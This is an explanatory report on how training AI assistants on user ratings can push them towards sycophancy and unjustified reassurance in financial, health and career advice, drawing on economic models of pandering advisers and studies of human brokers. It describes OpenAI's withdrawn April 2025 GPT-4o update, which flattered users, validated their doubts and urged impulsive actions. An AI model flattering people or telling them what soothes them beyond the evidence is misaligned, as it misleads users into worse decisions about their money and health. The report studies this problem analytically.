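# AI advisers trained on user satisfaction: reassurance and accuracy in advice on money, health and careers

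## What it means for an adviser to be trained on satisfaction

A satisfaction-optimised adviser is a human or AI adviser whose pay, ranking or training depends on how clients feel about the advice. Many human advisers fit this definition. A financial planner loses income when an unhappy client leaves, and some hospitals tie part of a doctor's pay to patient surveys. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have fit it since developers began training the language models behind them partly on which answers people rated higher. People who ask these assistants about savings, symptoms or a job usually want both accuracy and reassurance, which can conflict. Accuracy is how well the advice matches the facts and the client's prospects, including how sure anyone can be about them. Reassurance is advice that lowers the client's worry, whether or not the facts justify it.

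### One question, two answers

Suppose a saver put $20,000 into the shares of a single company, and they are now worth $13,000. She needs the money for a deposit on a flat in eighteen months, and she is sleeping badly. She asks an assistant whether to hold on, adding that she thinks she probably should. The assistant could soothe her by saying that markets go up and down, that patient investors come out ahead, and that she is showing a discipline most people lack. She would probably sleep better after that answer than after an accurate one. To answer accurately, the assistant would have to say that broad markets have usually recovered from their falls but single companies often don't, that the price she paid doesn't affect what the shares will do next, and that nobody can promise her a recovery in eighteen months, so she shouldn't count on one for money she can't do without.

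Comforting advice can also be accurate. Suppose the same saver had put retirement money, which she won't touch for thirty years, into a fund that owns thousands of companies, and the fund had fallen by the same third. It would be soothing and about right to tell her that markets have been through falls like this before and that she needn't do anything tonight. This is justified reassurance, and an adviser who withheld it might frighten her into selling at the bottom. The soothing answer about the single company is unjustified reassurance, though its wording and the relief it brings could be nearly identical. Someone grading the answers could not tell them apart without knowing what she owns and when she needs the money.

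An answer's tone is separate from its accuracy. An accurate answer to someone who has lost a third of her deposit can acknowledge how miserable that is and end with a plan for selling in stages. If she rates it above a curt answer with the same facts, that is not a problem. A finding that people prefer warm answers therefore does not by itself show that they prefer false ones.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the evidence supports, and it can alarm people as well as calm them. The saver leaned towards holding, so agreeing with her also meant comforting her. Had she been convinced that the whole market was going to zero and that she must sell everything, including her pension, a sycophantic assistant would have confirmed her fears. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company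 wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Economists use an older word, pandering, for something close to sycophancy in human advisers. An adviser panders by choosing to serve a client's mistaken belief because correcting it would pay less. A panderer knows the belief is mistaken and has worked out which advice pays more, but a model can be sycophantic without any such calculation.

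### Why the rating comes too early

Comfort is valuable in itself because people have anticipatory feelings, the hope or dread they feel now about an outcome still to come. An adviser who makes the saver's eighteen months bearable has helped her, even if her shares end up worth exactly what they would have been anyway. One well-known economic model, of "money doctors", is based on the idea that clients pay a trusted manager partly to make risk less frightening.

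A user can observe her own relief but not much else about the advice she gets. Economists call such services credence goods, meaning that the buyer cannot judge their quality well even after using them. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) gave the standard definition: an expert knows more about the quality the consumer needs than the consumer does. A diner knows by the end of a meal whether it was good, but a patient who recovers after an expensive treatment often can't tell whether a cheaper one would have worked. *Credence Goods, Costly Diagnosis, and Subjective Evaluation* (2014) lists medical and legal advice among the classic examples.

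Advice about a falling share is a hard case even by this standard. Users can rate the answer within seconds, but the result is a year and a half away and is mostly noise. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a holding like hers has one chance in four of regaining its purchase price in time. If the assistant gives the soothing answer to a thousand savers with similar holdings in different companies, about 250 will see their shares recover and remember the assistant as right. If it gives a thousand others the accurate answer and they all sell, about 250 will miss a recovery and may blame the assistant for costing them $7,000. Hindsight feedback, meaning a rating given after the consequences of the advice are known or simulated, would expose the soothing answer across the whole thousand, though any single saver would learn very little from her own case.

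### How ratings get into a model

Developers build an assistant in stages. According to OpenAI's description of its own process, the company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, then trains it on examples of ideal responses. Next, the model repeatedly receives a prompt and produces several responses, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This is called preference training when the scores represent people's preferences. Because nobody can hire enough people to rate every answer, developers can use a reward model, which is trained to predict human ratings and then scores another model's answers.

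Training strengthens whatever raised the score. If raters gave a soothing answer high marks, the model shifts towards such answers, whether the raters thought the answer was correct, felt better after reading it, or preferred it because it was shorter. The assistant can therefore learn to soothe without anyone writing a rule telling it to.

User approval is only one of the signals used in training, though. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its published rules of behaviour alongside whether users like the answers. When Anthropic wanted its model, Claude, to give franker advice about relationships, it had Claude write two responses to each invented scenario and a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles (*How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, 2026). Today's assistants are therefore trained only partly on user satisfaction,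 and how much it counts can change from one update to the next.

The clearest public example is OpenAI's April 2025 update, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment. User satisfaction can therefore shape an assistant through the choice of which version to release as well as through training. The account isn't enough to determine how much the clicks contributed, because it is OpenAI's own explanation of its mistake and several changes were made together.

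Companies can also aim for engagement, which is how often and how long people use a product. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent and clicks, but says the company does watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that the product is useful enough to come back to. That inference is reasonable when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, since they can see whether it works. It is much weaker for the saver. She may return because the advice helped, or because she is having another bad night after a soothing answer left her holding the same shares. Her rating records how she felt that evening, and neither the rating nor the return visit measures whether she has her deposit when she needs it.

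OpenAI has acknowledged part of the gap. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". Measuring satisfaction later should help where users eventually find out how things went, but with a credence good many of them never do.

### Three conflicts of interest

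People who distrust an adviser usually suspect a commission, such as one the adviser earns when a saver moves into a fund the adviser recommended. AI assistants are moving towards areas where commissions are common. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that connects to users' bank accounts, and described a future in which users could get a credit card recommendation and apply for the card inside ChatGPT, with the help of partners such as the financial software company Intuit. The announcement does not mention a commission.

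Revenue from use creates a looser conflict of interest. A company funded by subscriptions and advertising gains when people keep using its product, whatever they end up buying. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* makes the commercial case for advertising to people who are "close to a decision", provided the ads are clearly labelled and useful. By August 2026 the company had launched ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and it promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that they don't change the answers. Early in 2026, Search Engine Journal described Anthropic as marketing its refusal to run ads and Google as keeping them out of its Gemini assistant. Even if every such promise holds, a company whose revenue depends on use still has a reason to prefer an assistant that people enjoy talking to.

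Unlike commissions or a push for more usage, training on approval can bias advice without anyone intending it. A fund company pays commissions to increase sales, even if the adviser who receives them sincerely believes in the fund. A firm that sets out to raise usage has also chosen its goal. But OpenAI's rules discouraged sycophancy at the time of the April update, and the company still released a sycophantic model, which it then had to withdraw. The distinction is less clear if a firm trains a model on return visits or uses them to choose between versions, because revenue from use then becomes an approval signal too.

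The difference matters for remedies. Fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put the client's interest ahead of one's own. Morga (2026) reports in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice* that certified financial planners in the United States have this kind of legal responsibility and AI tools do not. One planner, Bobbi Rebell, told Morga that no AI is a fiduciary. Extending the duty to AI companies would bear directly on commissions. It is less obvious how it would affect a bias that serves nobody's interest and that the company may not have noticed.

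### How many people ask

The best recent US figure on the use of AI for financial guidance comes from a Gallup survey of 5,075 adults in March and April 2026. *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, by Kemp, reports that three-quarters had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those had used AI tools. That is roughly one adult in seven, somewhat fewer than the headline on Morga's article suggests. *The Early Adopters*, by Walster and Waters, reports an earlier survey, worded differently, in which the share using a chatbot for financial advice rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. OpenAI says more than 200 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar topics each month.

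Only 3% of Americans in the Gallup survey have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise. The differences by financial circumstances are more worrying. Among people who sought guidance, those under financial stress were somewhat more likely to have used AI than those whose finances supported the life they wanted (21% versus 15%), but far less likely to have used a professional adviser (14% versus 60%) who could check the AI's advice.

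Use of chatbots for health is higher. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a June 2026 survey. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI counts more than 300 million people a week with health questions, up from 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. Of the chatbot health users in the Pew survey, 95% called the information at least somewhat helpful. This figure measures satisfaction with a credence good, so it doesn't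 show how often the information was right.

Fewer figures are available for career advice. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 38% of employed US adults use chatbots for tasks at work, but drafting a report with a chatbot differs from asking it whether to resign. OpenAI's *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay, though one person can send many. The most direct evidence comes from a sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% sought personal guidance, and within that group Anthropic classed 27% as health and wellness, 26% as career and 11% as personal finance. Claude's users are not representative of the public. Some said they had turned to AI because they could not find or afford a professional.

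### The claim in testable form

The worry about advisers trained on user satisfaction is that people favor comforting advice, training makes the advisers give more of it, and people make worse decisions as a result. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other two are true.

The claim that people reward comfort means that they give higher ratings to advice that lowers their worry, even when it is less accurate. To test this, researchers have to keep tone the same across answers, or they could mistake a preference for kindness for a preference for falsehood. The claim would be false if people reliably picked the more accurate of two equally warm answers.

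If training on user approval encourages unjustified reassurance, a model trained more heavily on approval should give more of it than the same model trained less heavily on approval. Sycophancy in a finished product is weaker evidence of this effect, since the model could have picked up the habit elsewhere, such as from the text it first learned from. Developers can also counteract sycophancy. An automated grader found it in only 9% of the guidance conversations in Anthropic's sample.

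Whether sycophantic advice makes decisions worse depends on what the advice replaces. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 participants a range of choices, from portfolio allocation to sharing money with a stranger, with or without a chatbot to consult. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's initial leaning. Yet on tasks with a correct answer, people who consulted it did slightly better than people without a chatbot, by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also found a version prompted to be more sycophantic less useful and less enjoyable, which is evidence against the simplest form of the claim that people rate comforting advice more highly.

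These results should lower confidence in the full chain, but they don't settle the saver's case. The experiment varied agreement and flattery rather than relief from dread, and participants dividing up a small experimental budget have little reason to worry. The comparison with no chat at all is also only a partial test, because advice can be better than none and still leave people worse off than franker advice from the same model would have.

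## Economic models of advisers who calm or please their clients

Finance and health economists have separately modelled advisers who comfort their clients, and have reached rather different conclusions. In the best-known finance model, clients overpay a manager who calms them but are still better off than they would be alone. The doctor in the best-known health model gives worse advice because she cares about her patient's feelings, and a patient who understands this doesn't even feel better on average.

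### Paying to be less afraid

Professional fund managers have long trailed the market on average after fees, yet people keep hiring them. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) explain this by treating financial advice as a service like medicine. Most people know little about investing and are too nervous to take risks alone, so they pay someone they trust to take the risks with them. This trust comes from personal relationships, familiarity, advertising and schmoozing, and has little to do with a manager's past results.

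In the model, a client can leave her money in the bank or put a share x of it into a diversified risky portfolio. The portfolio is expected to earn R more per year than the bank, from which the manager takes a fee f. The variance of the returns, which measures how widely they swing, is σ (most textbooks write σ²). The client's anxiety about bearing risk with this particular manager is a. Her benefit over leaving everything in the bank is x(R − f) − (a/2)x²σ, which is the extra return she expects after the fee minus her discomfort with the risk.

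The expected return grows in proportion to x, but her discomfort grows with its square, so she invests only up to x = (R − f)/(aσ), beyond which the added worry outweighs the added return. If a manager she trusts halves her anxiety about any given investment, she invests twice as much in the same portfolio. Without a manager, she is assumed to be infinitely anxious and invests nothing. Gennaioli and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption, but their results require only that people take more risk with a manager than without one.

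Trust keeps competition from driving the fee down to the manager's costs, which the model sets at zero. Suppose two managers offer identical portfolios, and half the clients trust the first more while half trust the second more. A client who moves to the manager she trusts less sees her anxiety rise from a to a/τ, where τ varies among clients and is spread evenly between 1 − θ and 1. θ therefore measures how unevenly clients trust the two managers. At θ = 0 every client trusts them equally. At θ = 0.5 switching at most doubles a client's anxiety, and at θ = 1 it raises some clients' anxiety so much that they could hardly bear to switch.

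A manager who raises his fee slightly earns more from the clients who stay but loses those who are nearly indifferent between him and his rival. The two effects balance when the fee is f = (θ/(1+θ))·R/2. If the risky portfolio earns 6% more than the bank, the fee is 1.5% when θ = 1, 1% when θ = 0.5 and nothing when θ = 0. The fee does not depend on the general level of anxiety, a. Frightened clients invest less but pay the same rate as calm ones, because a manager's pricing power depends on how much worse clients would feel with his rival.

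For example, a client with $100,000 and an anxiety of a = 3 is offered a risky portfolio whose yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20%, so that σ = 0.04. At a fee of 1.5%, she invests $37,500 in it. She can expect it to earn $2,250 a year more than the bank would pay, of which the manager takes about $560. She trails the market, because an index fund with no fee would have left her the whole $2,250. But she would never have bought the index fund on her own, and she is about $1,690 better off than if she had left the money in the bank. Her remaining worry offsets half of that gain, leaving a net benefit equivalent to roughly $840 a year. The general formula for this net benefit is (R²/8aσ)·((2+θ)/(1+θ))². It is always positive, and it shrinks as clients become more anxious or more attached to one manager.

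The result depends on counting the client's calm as a real benefit. If her trust is partly an illusion, she may take more risk than is good for her. Gennaioli and colleagues mention this case but leave it mostly unexplored. They also assume that trust is permanent, but it isn't, and a client who takes risks because she trusts her adviser may lose her nerve in a crisis. In *Losing Trust in Money Doctors*, Weber and Dorn found that people who had delegated all their share investments were almost twice as likely to leave the stock market during the financial crisis as those who held individual shares.

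### When the client is wrong

So far the client has understood the returns correctly, and the manager's interests have matched hers fairly well. Pandering arises when she is mistaken. Suppose there are two funds with equal variances and unrelated returns. The first has done well lately and everyone is excited about it, but it will earn only 4% above the bank rate. The second is dull but will earn 6% above it. Clients believe the first will earn 8% and the second 4%.

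Managers charge a fixed fraction of whatever return the client believes in, and she also invests in proportion to that belief. Optimism therefore pays the manager twice, through a higher fee and through more money to charge it on, and his profit rises with the sum of the squared perceived returns, each divided by its variance. With equal variances the correct beliefs give 4² + 6² = 52, and the mistaken ones give 8² + 4² = 80. The mistake is worth about 54% more to the manager than the truth. For the same client as before, with θ = 1, the sums come out like this:

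| | Correct beliefs | Mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the exciting fund | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Money in the dull fund | $37,500 | $25,000 |
| Fees paid each year | $813 | $1,250 |
| Gain over the bank she expects, after fees | $2,438 | $3,750 |
| Gain over the bank she should expect, after fees | $2,438 | $2,250 |

The client takes on more risk, pays more for it and earns less. The manager hasn't lied to her, but he has offered the exciting fund at a price she is happy to pay. He could have priced it high enough to put her off, or sold the two funds only as a sensible mixture.

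By the same arithmetic, a manager can also gain from correcting clients. If they believe the two funds will earn only 2% and 4%, the sum falls to 20, and a manager who convinced them of the true returns would collect 2.6 times as much in fees. If they have the funds the wrong way round, expecting 6% from the first and 4% from the second, the sum is 52 either way, and he has no financial reason to correct them or to leave them alone. The manager's bias is therefore towards optimism, whatever the client believes.

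### What a good reputation is worth

Gennaioli and colleagues allow for the possibility that returns eventually expose pandering by letting managers differ in skill. After one period, clients compare the return they got with the return they expected and attribute part of the difference to skill. If the popular fund disappoints, they blame its manager and think better of a rival who held the unpopular one. When clients trust all managers equally, this is enough to rule out a market in which every manager panders. Competition has already pushed fees to zero, so a manager gives up nothing now by holding the unpopular fund and later gains a reputation for skill.

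Once clients are attached to their managers, honesty costs something. Gennaioli and colleagues could not solve the model for every degree of attachment, so they worked out the extreme case in which no client ever leaves. Even there a bad result hurts, since disappointed clients hand over less money next time. Let v be the variance of skill among managers, η the variance of luck and k = v/η. Let δ be the weight the manager gives to future profits. If clients overrate the exciting fund and underrate the dull one by the same amount, every manager panders when

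δ·k(1+k)/(1+2k) < (H² − D²)/(2H·G),

where H and D are the returns clients expect from the exciting fund and the dull one, and G is the two errors added together.

Suppose clients expect 7% and 3% when the truth is 4% and 6%. The right-hand side is then about 0.48. For the left-hand side, suppose a typical manager's skill adds or subtracts two percentage points a year, while luck moves his returns by twenty. That makes k equal to 0.01, and the left-hand side is about 0.01 even for a manager who cares as much about the future as the present. The right-hand side is nearly fifty times larger, so the manager does better by pandering. These inputs are invented, but large changes to them would not alter the conclusion, because one year's return is such weak evidence of skill.

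An adviser who badly wants to be thought accurate has a reason not to flatter clients, but may still not be candid. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) analyses an expert who wants to seem well informed and whose clients later learn what happened. The expert typically prefers not to report her information truthfully, and can credibly pass on only part of it. If her private evidence points to a surprising outcome, she may find it safer to stay close to what people already expect.

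### The laboratory test

The central claim, that trust makes people take more risk with the same investment, is hard to test in real markets because the managers people trust may also be better at investing. Germann, Loos and Weber (2018), in *Trust and Delegated Investing*, avoided this problem by giving the managers in their experiment no work to do. They recruited 114 people, nearly all students, at the University of Mannheim. Participants first played a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenters triple it, and the recipient decides how much to give back. Each participant then acted as an investor and saw how much two other participants, now assigned the role of money managers, had been willing to return.

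The investor decided separately for each manager how much of 100 units to put into a risky asset with a mean return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. The asset was the same under both managers, and the investor knew the odds. The fee was 1.5% with the manager who had returned more in the trust game and 0.75% with the other, and neither manager received any of it. An investor interested only in risk and return should have put more money with the manager with the lower fee.

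Investors instead put 46.15% of their money at risk with the more trustworthy manager and 29.27% with the cheaper one. Because they took more risk with the more trustworthy manager, their expected return after fees was also higher, at 2.07% against 1.54%. When the two managers had returned equal amounts, investors tended to favour the cheaper one, as they should. In a separate task, investors who had just invested with a manager charging 0.75% named the fee at which they would make the same investment with the more trustworthy manager. The average answer was 1.95%, though no money depended on it.

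The result fits the theory, but fear is not the only possible reason for it. Afterwards, 66 of the participants said they had believed that trustworthy managers would get better returns, which the experiment's design made impossible. Among the 36 who said they had not believed this, the gap was still 14 points. A wish to reward decent behaviour is harder to rule out as an explanation, even though investing more could not benefit the manager. Half the participants said they had wanted to do this, and among the 36 who said they had not, the gap fell to under 9 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. In such a small group, that could reflect too little data or a weak effect.

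*Trust and delegated investing* (Germann, Mertes and colleagues, 2025), the published version, partly settles this. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Trust vs fees*, an account from the university of one of the researchers, it adds an experiment whose investors had not played the trust game, to weaken the wish to reward. Another experiment replaced the trust game with photographs of managers. Investors also still took more risk with the more trustworthy manager when both charged the same fee. So trust does seem to make people take more risk. However, the experimenters inferred the drop in anxiety from the investments. The original experiment also did not test pandering, because everyone was shown the true odds.

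### The doctor who hates giving bad news

In these models, a money manager calms people for profit. Health economists have asked what happens when the adviser cares only about the client's welfare, including her hopes and fears. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy (2004) ask how much such an adviser should tell the client. Their example is a patient awaiting an operation that may be low-risk or high-risk. The doctor knows which it is and can prove it.

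*New Developments in Physician Agency*, a survey of this literature by Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), gives the formulas. Let p, initially one half, be the probability the patient gives to the low-risk operation. While she waits, a patient who would rather not know has feelings worth h·p − b(p − ½)², where h stands for hope and b is the discomfort of having the matter settled early. For a patient who wants to know, the minus sign becomes a plus. If h and b are both 1, the feelings of the patient who would rather not know are worth 0.5 in ignorance, 0.75 after good news and −0.25 after bad news. Good and bad news are equally likely, so knowing is worth 0.25 on average, and the kindest policy is to tell her nothing.

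But the doctor can't keep to that policy. When the news is good, she tells the patient, because doing so raises the patient from 0.5 to 0.75. The patient knows her doctor is kind, so she takes silence to mean that the operation is high-risk. Because silence no longer protects anyone, the doctor ends up telling every patient everything, including those who would have been happier not knowing.

The patient in Caplin and Leahy's model has no decision to make, but in Kőszegi's *Emotional Agency* (2006) she does, and the doctor's opinion is a judgement that the doctor can't prove. The patient's welfare is w times her hopes plus (1 − w) times how things turn out, and the doctor's only aim is to maximise it. One action suits patients with good prospects and the other suits patients with poor ones. For example, doctors treat a curable cancer aggressively but offer comfort care for a terminal one.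 The patient can therefore learn about her prospects from what the doctor recommends.

An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Patients' prospects are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Aggressive treatment is right for those above 50 and comfort care for those below. A patient who gets the wrong care loses one point for every point between her prospects and 50. Feelings make up a quarter of welfare. If the doctor always recommended the right care, patients sent for aggressive treatment would expect a result of 75 on average, and those sent for comfort care would expect 25.

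For a patient at 49, recommending treatment would do one point of harm and raise her hopes by 50. A kind doctor therefore recommends it, and does the same at 48 and at 45. Patients who understand their doctor start to discount the good news, which reduces the temptation to shade the advice but doesn't remove it. Eventually the doctor recommends comfort care only below about 34, and 16 patients in every hundred have treatment that does them more harm than good. Patients sent for treatment then expect only 65. Those sent for comfort care expect 17, because they get that advice only when their cases are very bad. Average results fall from 50 to about 48.7, and average hopes fall with them, since patients who aren't fooled can expect only what they will actually get.

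Kőszegi proves the general result that the adviser always recommends the bad-news action too rarely. The advice gets worse as the client's feelings get stronger. In the example, once feelings make up more than about 57% of welfare, the doctor would recommend treatment whatever she saw, and the patient would learn nothing from her. The advice usually improves when mistakes do more harm. If each point of distance from the line took away two points instead of one, the doctor would come down only to about 42.

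Proof, such as a test result, only partly solves the problem. If the patient knows that the doctor has the result, she discloses it whether it is good or bad, as in Caplin and Leahy's model. If the doctor might not have it, she can share good results and withhold bad ones, letting the patient suppose that she doesn't know either. She then discloses bad results only when silence would lead the patient into a serious mistake.

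All this assumes a patient who sees through her doctor. Kőszegi also considers one who takes every recommendation at face value. In the example, this patient's average hopes rise to 58 while her results slip to 48.6, and her total welfare is 51, slightly more than honest advice would give her. Whether she is really better off depends on whether false hope is worth anything, and the same question arises in the money-doctors model when trust is an illusion. For someone who has to find a deposit in eighteen months, the 48.6 for results seems the more important number.

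### Which premises hold for an AI adviser

The money-doctors model assumes that people feel less afraid when they act on the word of an adviser they trust. Germann and Merkle (2023), in *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, let young adults tie their payment to a human fund manager or to an algorithm, and found that participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who produced them. This removes one objection to applying the model to AI, but people can be willing to use an algorithm without being soothed by it. In the model, trust comes more from familiarity and conversation than from results. Since a chatbot can converse at any hour, it could plausibly reduce fear in the same way, but these experiments don't show whether it does.

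Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, shows that fear can keep patients away from doctors and from health information they could easily get. Barigozzi and Levaggi suggest that such patients may search the internet because it tells them less than a doctor would. If the same is true of chatbots, some anxious users come to them hoping for a vague answer.

The premise about fees fails most clearly for AI assistants. In the model, a manager panders because he takes a percentage of the client's money, so he profits from every extra dollar she invests in the wrong fund. A company that charges a flat subscription for its assistant earns the same whether she buys the exciting fund or leaves her savings in the bank. Gennaioli and colleagues analyze a version close to this case, in which trust adds a fixed amount of comfort whatever the client invests in. People still pay for an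 adviser who trails the market, but the strong incentive to pander disappears. A subscription by itself gives a company no reason to inflate anyone's expectations, though commissions on the products its assistant recommends would bring back some of that incentive.

Training on approval creates a different incentive, which Kőszegi's model of a doctor describes better. The weight the doctor puts on her patient's feelings, w, resembles the weight a developer gives to user ratings, and 1 − w resembles the weight given to signals for correctness. The resemblance is loose, because the doctor cares about feelings as part of her patient's welfare and knows the truth when she shades it, and neither has to be true of a language model. But the prediction carries over well enough to test. Shading should increase with the weight on approval and decrease as mistakes become more serious, provided the training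 penalises serious mistakes more. Neither economic model covers an assistant that agrees with a user's worst fears, since the clients in both are always happier with good news.

An AI adviser also serves both people who want every detail and people who would rather not have it. Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2011), in *The supply of information in an emotional setting*, drop the assumption that the doctor knows which kind of patient she has. Their example is a heart patient with a 40% chance of living two years and a 60% chance of living ten. The doctor can tell him these odds or only the average of 6.8 years. They conclude that when an adviser misjudges what the client wants to know, the client disregards the advice altogether. A single default style would be wrong for many users, though an assistant, like a doctor, can ask them how much they want to know.

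Reputation should work better for AI advisers because they have so many users. Hindsight feedback from thousands of users would make k, which compares skill with luck, much larger than it is for a fund manager with one noisy return a year. But someone has to collect that feedback, and users must then be willing to switch. Their attachment to one assistant matters as much as clients' attachment to a human manager.

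Retraining changes the doctor's problem the most. She fails because she decides patient by patient, and a little kindness seems harmless each time. Kőszegi shows that if she could publicly commit to recommending comfort care exactly when it was right, patients who understood this would have better results and, on average, higher hopes. Doctors cannot easily make that commitment, because no rule covers every case that calls for their judgement. A developer can come closer by training one policy into every copy of a model and publishing the rules it is meant to follow.

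The promise helps only if users believe it, and they have little evidence for judging it. Kőszegi's patient knows how her doctor behaves and discounts his good news accordingly, but users may not know how an assistant behaves because its developer can change it overnight. Users who had learned to distrust a flattering version would keep discounting good news from an honest successor, and might sell in a panic when it rightly told them to hold. If an update makes a candid assistant more soothing, as OpenAI's did in April 2025, users who haven't noticed will feel better but do worse, like the naive patient.

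## Field evidence on human financial advisers and doctors

In Gennaioli and colleagues' model, a nervous saver gains from an overpriced manager she trusts, but he doesn't correct her mistakes when he profits from them. Researchers can test both predictions fairly well in finance, because investment firms keep records of what every client bought and earned. Medical studies cover far more people, but researchers have more trouble separating the effect of pleasing patients from that of treating sick ones.

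### What advised savers earn

Human advisers' record on returns is mostly poor. *Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto and Rossi, 2020), a review of automated investment services, summarises two earlier studies. Hackethal, Haliassos and Jappelli found that advised accounts did worse than unadvised ones, largely because they traded more often, which earned the advisers commissions. Foerster and colleagues found that clients who trusted their advisers more also took more risk, as the money-doctors model predicts, but that the extra return did not cover the extra fees.

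Neither result shows how the same clients would have done without an adviser. People who want help with investing probably invest worse without it than people who never wanted help, so do-it-yourself investors are a bad comparison group. A cheap index fund is also a bad comparison, because the clients might never have bought one. The ideal experiment would take people who want an adviser and randomly assign half of them to go without one.

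Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, found something close to this in the retirement plan of Oregon's public universities. Until October 2007, new members could invest through a company whose brokers met them in person, or choose their own funds from another company's menu. In November 2007, the plan closed the broker company to new members and added a provider that put people into a target date fund unless they chose otherwise. A target date fund holds a mix of shares and bonds suited to the year someone expects to retire, and moves towards bonds as that year approaches.

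Chalmers and Reuter used age, salary, education and similar facts to predict which employees would want a broker. When brokers were available, 39.2% of the quarter most likely to want one chose the broker company, against 14.8% of the quarter least likely to. They then applied the same prediction to employees who joined after the brokers had gone. In this group, 47.5% of those most likely to have wanted a broker put their money in a target date fund, against 28.7% of those least likely to. The prediction is imprecise, since most people in the top quarter never used an available broker, but it makes the target date fund a reasonable guess at what many broker clients would have held without a broker.

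In Chalmers and Reuter's 2018 draft, broker clients earned 1.85% a year after fees between 1999 and 2009, while target date funds matched to their ages earned 4.83%. Some of the gap was luck, because the funds held fewer shares early in the period and more towards the end. After adjusting for several kinds of market risk, the gap was about 2.1 percentage points a year, or roughly $1,050 on a $50,000 account. Broker fees, which averaged 0.90%, account for a little under half of it. Employees who chose their own funds also trailed the target date funds, though by less (1.65 points before adjusting for risk).

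Brokers did help with fear, or at least with its usual consequence, which is avoiding stocks. Before target date funds arrived, the menu company put undecided members into a money market fund, which is close to holding cash. Chalmers and Reuter compared employees who were likely to want a broker and had one with equally likely employees who didn't. The broker clients' portfolios were more sensitive to the stock market, and a 10% market fall would have cost them about two percentage points more. The money-doctors model assumes this behaviour. But the target date funds carried about as much risk as the brokers' portfolios, and nobody had to persuade members to take it.

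The answer to the question in the paper's title depends on what a saver would otherwise do. A broker who steers her into overpriced share funds may still do her good if she would otherwise leave everything in cash, but costs her money if her employer would otherwise put her in a sensible default fund. The study is limited because university staff are not typical savers, and the direct comparison of people who joined just before and just after the change covers only one year, 2009. Employees also still chose whether to use a broker, so some of the difference in risk-taking may come from the sort of person who wanted one.

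### The undercover audit

Account records show what clients bought but not what their advisers told them. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to pose as clients and record the advice. Schoar (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, gives results from an enlarged sample of 456 visits to advisers around Boston and New York. Each auditor followed one of four scripts:

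| What the client already held | What the client asked about | Is the idea good for the client? | Does it pay the adviser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in sectors that had recently done well | Putting a large share into those sectors | No | Yes |
| 30% in the shares of the client's employer | Putting a large share into those shares | No | No |
| A well-spread portfolio of index funds | Investing in index funds | Yes | No |
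| Cash and bank deposits | General advice | (comparison group) | |

The scripts help distinguish the desire to please a client from concern for accuracy, two motives that usually occur together. An adviser who wanted only to please would have praised all three ideas, while one who cared only about accuracy would have warned against the hot sectors and the employer's shares and left the index funds unchanged.

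The advisers often disagreed with clients, suggesting a change of strategy in 67% of visits and encouraging the client to do more of the same in only 13%. But they objected most strongly to index funds, the only portfolio that needed no change. Compared with clients chasing hot sectors, clients with index funds were 28 percentage points less likely to be encouraged and 40 points more likely to be told not to put more into what they had. Clients with too many of their employer's shares were also about 17 points less likely to be encouraged than the trend-chasers. These comparisons rest on only about 200 visits, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the ordering is still informative.

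Advisers recommended index funds in 10% of all visits and actively managed funds, which charge more to try to beat the market, in 50%. The bias was stronger among brokers than among advisers with a fiduciary duty, which suggests that pay contributed to it.

After each visit, the auditors said whether they would go back to that adviser with their own money, and in 70% of cases they would. Schoar doesn't break this figure down by the advice given, but even if the auditors would have gone back to every adviser who recommended index funds, those visits would account for at most 10 of the 70 percentage points. So at least six in seven of the advisers they would have gone back to had not recommended index funds. A good impression was therefore very weak evidence that an adviser had suggested the cheap option, though this doesn't prove that the auditors liked bad advice, because an adviser can be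 useful without mentioning index funds. Schoar and Sun later tested more directly whether clients can recognise good advice.

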